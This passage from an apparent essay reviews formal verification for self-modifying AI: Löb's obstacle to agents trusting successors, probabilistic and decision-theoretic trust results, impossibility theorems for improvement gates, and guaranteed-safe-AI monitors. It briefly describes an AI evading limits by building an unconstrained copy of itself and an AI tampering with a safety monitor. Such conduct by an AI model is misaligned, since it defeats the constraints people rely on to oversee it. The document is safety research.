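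Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites for which the machine has proved a target theorem, but there may be very few such rewrites. The machine with 900 steps left could prove a target theorem because its axioms limited what any program could earn, including one chosen by faulty reasoning, but designers will rarely know a limit that tight.

### From proof to probability

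Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried to get around these limits in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) by replacing proof with degrees of belief. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, in such a way that

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

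The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to within any margin $\varepsilon$ above zero, but it need not know them exactly. This imprecision is enough to avoid contradiction. Let $L$ be the sentence "$L$ has a probability below 1/2". If $P(L)$ were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of $L$. If $P(L)$ were above 1/2, the system would be certain that $L$ is false. Both cases are contradictory, so $P(L)$ is exactly 1/2. The system is certain that $P(L)$ is within a billionth of 1/2 but unsure whether it is slightly below 1/2.

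This did not produce a usable tiling agent. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system procrastinates in almost the same way as a proof-based one, and computing its probabilities is infeasible. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that tiling might be much easier there, but he gave no tiling result.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) contains such results. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. The paper studies updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would face. In UDT 1.0, the simpler of two versions, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately.

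An agent that makes each choice separately can get a worse result than if it chose them together. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it will pick red, although green both times would pay more. This agent would have a reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases.

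The main theorem states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If $a_m$ is any self-modifying action and $u$ is utility, then

$$E(u \mid a_m) \;\leq\; \max_{a\ \text{not self-modifying}} E(u \mid a).$$

It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and this response is not itself a self-modification.
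- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: forcing a later action has the same expected utility as taking that action without being forced.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that its best choice in the other situation, considered alone, also belongs to the best combination of choices.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow its own decision rule, though it need not know what the rule will select.
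- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects that leaving the later choice to a search for the best combination will do at least as well as the best pair of actions it could name now.

The proof covers these in turn. Under the fairness assumption, a self-modification is worth no more than some pair of actions, one now and one later. The agent expects its own rule to do at least as well as the best such pair, so it gains nothing by forcing the later action. The argument respects the Vingean principle because the agent never has to predict which action it will take.

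The faith assumption comes close to violating that principle, though. As Demski and colleagues acknowledge, the agent has to know (or overestimate) the exact value of a choice it has not yet made. They call their results mathematical sketches. Limited Self-Modification is also a severe restriction for long chains of successors, because it excludes rewrites that lead to further rewrites. And the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to tamper with itself, which doesn't give $A_1$ the reason it needs to approve a new agent.

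*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the faith assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem holds to within $\varepsilon$, meaning that no self-modification looks better by more than that. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the paper proves that the average error tends to zero under further assumptions. One version requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

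An average can tend to zero even if the agent makes infinitely many errors. If the agent erred on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 errors in the first million rounds, yet the average would still tend to zero. That may be acceptable when each error costs a little money, but not when a single error can permanently ruin the goals. Trying every combination is dangerous for the same reason. The paper also keeps the limit on self-modification and leaves open what happens when a successor learns with a separate system of its own.

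### Does a real AI face this obstacle?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the difficulty to stop anyone from building AI, and so far it hasn't. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems test their rewrites without proving anything about a successor. MIRI conceded that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but defended the work by arguing that proofs appeared to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning and that the lessons might carry over.

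Critics objected that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, and that an agent can pick successors whose code is easy to analyse. For example, an agent that wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one can prove that both give the same output for every list, without proving anything about the soundness of its successor's reasoning. Because this proof only compares the successor with the present agent, it shows that the change does no harm, but not that either agent is safe.

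Defenders answer that this kind of analysis needs the code, and the millionth agent's code does not exist when designers build the first agent. The argument for trusting the millionth agent therefore has to be general, along the lines of "its predecessor builds only safe agents, because the one before built only safe agents", and this kind of argument runs into Löb's theorem. Critics also note that people predict their own behaviour tolerably well without proving themselves consistent. Defenders doubt that a person could make a billion changes to their own mind on that basis and keep the same values.

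Some critics would instead leave a small top level permanently unmodified. The system could rewrite its planner freely, but a fixed checker would review each act before it happened, so no agent would have to approve a successor's reasoning in advance. This avoids the obstacle when the checker can establish that an act is safe without considering later acts. But whether it is safe to build a factory may depend on how the system will run it next year, through acts that the same checker approves. To rely on those later approvals, the checker would have to prove that whatever it approves is safe, which is step 2 again. A fixed checker also becomes harder to keep if the system spreads across many computers, which Fallenstein and Soares think a self-improving AGI may want to do.

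The critics seem to be right about small, local rewrites, which may be most of the rewrites an AI makes. The obstacle matters when an agent needs near-certainty about a successor it cannot examine in detail.

### Trusting one proof at a time

Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that formal systems can verify their own consistency. His main case is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let $C(x)$ mean "$x$ does not encode a PA proof of $0=1$". Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove the single sentence "for all $x$, $C(x)$". Artemov considers this sentence stronger than consistency as David Hilbert originally meant it, because PA's axioms also allow "non-standard" numbers, which do not encode any actual finite proof.

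He replaces the sentence with the infinite list $C(0), C(1), C(2), \dots$, each item of which PA proves. He also gives a program $s$ that produces these proofs, and PA proves that the program always works:

$$\mathrm{PA} \vdash \forall x\,[\,s(x) \text{ is a proof of } C(x)\,].$$

Given a PA proof, the program finds a limit on the complexity of the proof's formulas and uses a definition of truth that works up to that limit. It then shows that every line of the proof is true, so $0=1$ cannot be one of the lines. No single definition of truth covers all formulas, so the program needs new definitions as the proofs get more complex.

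The formula alone is easier to satisfy than it looks. Artemov describes a trick program that checks whether $x$ encodes a proof of $0=1$. If it doesn't, the program writes out the calculation that shows this, and if it does, the program derives $C(x)$ from the contradiction. PA also proves that this program always works, even though it would work equally well for an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes it by also requiring an ordinary mathematical argument for consistency that is convincing on its own.

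Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents formal systems from verifying their actual derivations. For $A_1$, the important word is "actual". For any particular proof $t$ and statement $\varphi$, PA does prove "if $t$ is a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". But $A_1$ has to decide whether to build $A_0$ before $A_0$ has found a proof, so it needs this for all $t$ at once:

$$\forall t\,[\,t \text{ is a proof of } W(b) \rightarrow W(b)\,].$$

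That is another way of writing $\Box W(b) \rightarrow W(b)$, so Löb's theorem applies as before. Artemov says that his kind of proof does not establish the general statement. PA proves that every case has a proof, but concluding from this that every case is true requires the trust in PA that $A_1$ lacks.

$A_1$ can therefore trust each proof it has seen. But if $A_0$ shows $A_1$ a proof that 2 and 6 are correct, $A_1$ can write the numbers itself.

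## The 2014 survey and the limits examined since

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey covers the verify-before-modify rule along with dozens of other safety proposals. It was published as a MIRI technical report in July 2013 and online as a journal article in December 2014. Its section on formal verification is about a page long and describes the Gödel machine and three less demanding designs.

### Safe operators, scaffolding and GOLEM

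Diana Spears looked for "safe" learning operators, kinds of change that can never break a constraint the system already obeys. Suppose a robot arm's controller is a diagram of states, with arrows for the permitted moves, and the constraint is that the arm never swings while someone is inside its cage. If learning deletes an arrow, every run of the new controller was already a possible run of the old one, so the constraint still holds. One proof about deletion covers any number of deletions, and no agent has to trust a successor's reasoning. But an agent that can only delete arrows won't learn much. Deletion can also break a different kind of requirement, such as one that the arm eventually finish every job, because the deleted arrow may have been the only way to finish.

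Steve Omohundro's scaffolding strategy begins with AI systems of limited power and uses formal proofs to show that they cannot violate their safety constraints. People then use those systems to design more capable ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that a capable system might treat a constraint as one more problem to solve. For example, a system that is only allowed to improve itself slowly could build a copy without that limit. The proofs would therefore have to cover everything the system builds, so this strategy also faces the problem of successors.

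Ben Goertzel's GOLEM (goal-oriented learning meta-architecture) is a wrapper for other AGI designs. It makes a change only if it predicts that the changed system will be better at achieving the original goal. Goertzel argues that such a system would probably either keep its original goals or stop acting. The survey files GOLEM under formal verification, but GOLEM relies on predictions rather than proofs, and a small chance of error in each prediction could add up over many changes. Stopping is also safe only in some jobs. A system that runs hospital ventilators, for example, could harm patients by stopping.

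### The survey's objections

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could state an AGI's goals formally enough to prove things about them. They thought the question of whether a code change preserves the goal of respecting human values was much more open-ended than anything in cryptography, and perhaps impossible to answer. A Gödel machine's hardware axioms describe bits in memory, so someone would have to define respect in terms that connect to those bits before proving a theorem about it.

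They also warned that a theorem is only as reliable as its assumptions, so the proofs would need accurate models of the AGI's hardware and software. Cryptographers had already learned this from SSH, a protocol that encrypts connections between computers. Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre published a security proof for variants of SSH in 2002. In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson showed how to recover 32 bits of hidden text from the widely used program OpenSSH. Each attempt had about a 1 in 262,000 chance of success.

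The theorem was correct, but it assumed that each encrypted packet arrived whole. In practice, data arrives in pieces, and the receiver decrypts the start of a packet first to learn the packet's length. An attacker could pass off a captured block as the start of a new packet, then send more data a little at a time and count how much the receiver accepted before it reported an error. The count revealed the length the receiver had read, which was part of the text hidden in the captured block.

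Despite these doubts, Sotala and Yampolskiy called proof "the only way of achieving high confidence" that a system is safe. They concluded that people should at least attempt it, because even a mild drift from an AGI's original goals might be catastrophic. They added that rewarding an AGI for behaving well in tests would not guarantee safe behaviour in other situations. MIRI (2014) quoted engineers who similarly found it impossible to test every state and input of complex autonomous systems.

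Testing is therefore not enough, but proof may not be either, because the model of the hardware and its surroundings could be wrong. The survey gives formal verification a more modest role than its slogan suggests. For the long term, it favours AGIs that learn human values or resemble human minds, with formal verification as a tool for keeping those values intact during self-modification.

*AGI Safety Literature Review*, a 2018 survey by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, has no section on formal verification. The survey reports that a tool called Reluplex had verified properties of neural networks with 300 units, which was a breakthrough at the time, though such networks are tiny compared with today's models. It also sets out three conditions for the argument that an agent will want to keep its goals. The agent must judge future scenarios by its current utility function, it must be able to predict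 how a self-modification will affect its behaviour, and the utility function must not reward self-modification. Some common learning algorithms fail one of the first two conditions, and a utility function learned from data may fail the third, so Yudkowsky's murder-pill argument gives little assurance that such systems will keep their goals.

### A program that does the opposite

Two papers from 2026 examine whether a reliable verifier for self-modifying AI can exist. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate, a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. They prove that no gate is both sound, meaning it accepts only real improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts all of them.

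The proof uses a very simple score $J$. A program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 with output 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Let $p$ be a program that scores 0, and let $V$ be any gate. Now build a program $q$ that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q.\end{cases}$$

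A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and the gate has rejected a real improvement. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, even if it may err up to a third of the time. Requiring it only to pick one improvement from a list that contains some doesn't help either.

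The theorem does not refute the verify-before-modify rule, though, because safety depends on soundness, and the rule was never claimed to be complete. A gate that requires a proof finds none for $q$ and rejects it, so the agent loses an improvement but keeps its goals. Moser and colleagues make the same point about the Gödel machine. Given a sound proof system, a proof-based gate is sound, but it must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list every update such a gate would ever accept, but no program can list all the real improvements, because that would require recognising every program that runs forever.

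Both guarantees hold again if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and gives each a fixed number of steps. It can then run them all and compare their scores. The program $q$ can no longer break the guarantees because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more steps than it is allowed.

But the gate now guarantees only a score measured under a time limit. An agent might solve all ten of its tasks correctly but too slowly to count, so that its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. If each update makes the agent fast enough on one more task but makes it fail another, then after five updates the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Each of those updates could come with a valid proof that the measured score rises.

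### Does safety require an AI to stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The central theorem concerns a fixed update procedure $\Phi$, which turns any program $x$ into its next version $\Phi(x)$. Let $P$ be the set of safe behaviours and $\varphi_x$ the behaviour of program $x$. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to

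$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\},$$

the set of programs whose status, safe or unsafe, survives the update.

The theorem assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, not on how its code is written. It also assumes that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after the update. Under these assumptions, keeping the same safety status after the update is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

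The strong conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers programs whose present safety is unknown. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update produces a program that answers no input except possibly 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present program is safe can predict the result.

Other update procedures make that prediction impossible. Suppose a program is "safe" if it outputs 1 on input 0, and each new version first runs the old version on input 1, then copies the old version's behaviour only if that run ends. Even if we know the old version is safe, the new one is safe only if the run ends, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will.

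The verify-before-modify rule forbids such procedures. If an agent makes only rewrites that it has soundly proved safe, its updates never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem's assumption fails. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies when designers restrict the permitted rewrites, though this somewhat reduces the capacity for self-improvement. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues had similarly proposed building AI systems from a finite set of operations with proofs of alignment. Whether anyone could build a general intelligence under such restrictions is an open engineering question, but Gumbau Mezquita rules this out by definition, treating unrestricted self-modification as part of being general.

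Another theorem in the paper shows that if a verifier checks only a finite set of inputs at each stage, a system can pass every check forever by behaving well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a warning about testing, but a proof works from the code and can cover every input at once, as Intel's proofs did for instructions with $2^{160}$ possible inputs.

### One machine or all machines

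Every real computer has finite memory, so a deterministic one without outside input must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. In principle, an examiner could follow it until then and settle any question about its behaviour. Outside input increases the number of cases, but that number is still finite if the surroundings are finite too. Melo and colleagues rely on a version of this point.

Gumbau Mezquita answers with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations among them, such as a grid that records a computer's memory at each step. Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. Such a program would eventually list the sentence "no finite grid records a complete run of this machine" for every machine that never halts, which would solve the halting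 problem.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that settles every question about machines of all sizes, but it has little bearing on one given machine, which is a single structure or a limited family of them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a fixed finite structure is decidable, but replies that the guarantee must also hold for whatever configuration self-modification produces next. If the rewritten code stays in the same memory, though, it is just another state of the same machine, and a check of every reachable state already includes it. If the agent moves to a larger computer, it needs a new proof about that computer, but this requirement doesn't depend on a method that settles every question. Many particular statements about all sizes have easy proofs, such as that every finite, non-empty queue has a last person.

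The cost of checking is a much better objection. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

possible states. An examiner who checked a billion billion of them per second would need about $6 \times 10^{64}$ years. An ordinary laptop has tens of billions of bits or more.

A proof can sometimes avoid the search. Suppose the 300 bits hold a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step. Adding 2 never changes the last bit, so the counter is never odd. This argument works for a counter of any length, but not every safe machine has such a pattern. Checking a compactly described machine is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. If every safe machine had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and PSPACE would be the same class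 of problems, and most computer scientists believe they are different. Designers who want short, quickly checkable proofs must therefore choose machines that have them.

### Who finds the proofs?

When the survey appeared, theorem provers needed people to guide them through any large proof. This was still partly true years later. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the software verification company Galois, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a human "project manager" for the whole job.

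By autumn 2026, dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Another team of agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, had produced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

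Both teams had a human proof to follow, which nobody has for the safety of an AGI. But AI systems now find new proofs too, including OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss the verify-before-modify rule just because the proofs it requires would be too long for people to write.

The survey's two main objections remain. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can read the formal version and see that it is the right theorem. Nobody can yet write a comparable formal statement of "respects human values". AI can draft candidates, but someone still has to judge whether a draft captures the intended meaning. A better prover also doesn't by itself make the model of the hardware more accurate.

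At Intel, a faster prover might have caught the two bugs that were missed because proofs were unfinished, but not the three that came from wrong specifications. A stronger prover could even make a wrong specification more dangerous, because it would find more rewrites that meet its wording but not its intent.

### Proving things about outcomes

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a way around the problem of stating an AI's goals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose many co-authors include Omohundro. They would leave the goals alone and prove things about what the AI does to the world. Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee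 can be a probability. In a simple version, the verifier shows for every possible world $M$ that the model allows that

$$\Pr_M(\text{the AI's actions violate the specification}) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a risk that people have agreed to accept.

Suppose an AI controls the outflow gate of a reservoir whose level must never exceed 100 metres. In the world model, rivers raise the level by at most 3 centimetres an hour, the gate takes up to two hours to open, and once open it drains 5 centimetres an hour. A monitor takes over and opens the gate whenever the level reaches 99.90 metres. By the time the gate is open, the level is at most 99.96 metres, and then it falls. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on how the AI works. Below 99.90 metres, the AI can use the gate in any way, have any goals and rewrite itself any number of times, as long as it cannot tamper with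 the monitor or damage the gate.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. A storm that raised the reservoir's level by 6 centimetres an hour could bring it to 100.02 metres before the gate was open, and the proof would still be valid. Dickson argued that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model, and that the necessary measurements are often out of reach. For instance, proving that a laboratory machine could never print a DNA sequence that harms someone would require a model of how arbitrary biological molecules affect the human body. He did not expect more capable AI to remove these limits soon. He also pointed out that a proof shipped with a device can't show that the device matches its description, so someone has to inspect it.

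Defenders of the programme reply that a world model need not be complete. Reservoir engineers assume an inflow worse than any they expect and add a margin, rather than simulating every raindrop. A DNA machine could refuse every sequence outside a list that biologists have approved. This would also block useful new sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine obeys the list. A written model also exposes its assumptions to criticism, so a hydrologist can object that the figure of 3 centimetres is too low.

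This reply works where someone can name a worst case. Hydrologists can do so, at least roughly, for the flow of a river. An AI that advises millions of people has no obvious equivalent of 3 centimetres an hour, because nobody knows how to put a limit on what a persuasive sentence might lead someone to do.

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, directed by Dalrymple. AI provers have since made the verifier far more practical, but they have helped much less with the world model and the specification. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 come with test results but no guarantee of this kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical self-improving systems also rely on statistical tests and benchmarks in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. The best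 near-term prospects for guaranteed safe AI are probably in software, where much of the world model is the definition of a programming language, which people can write down exactly.
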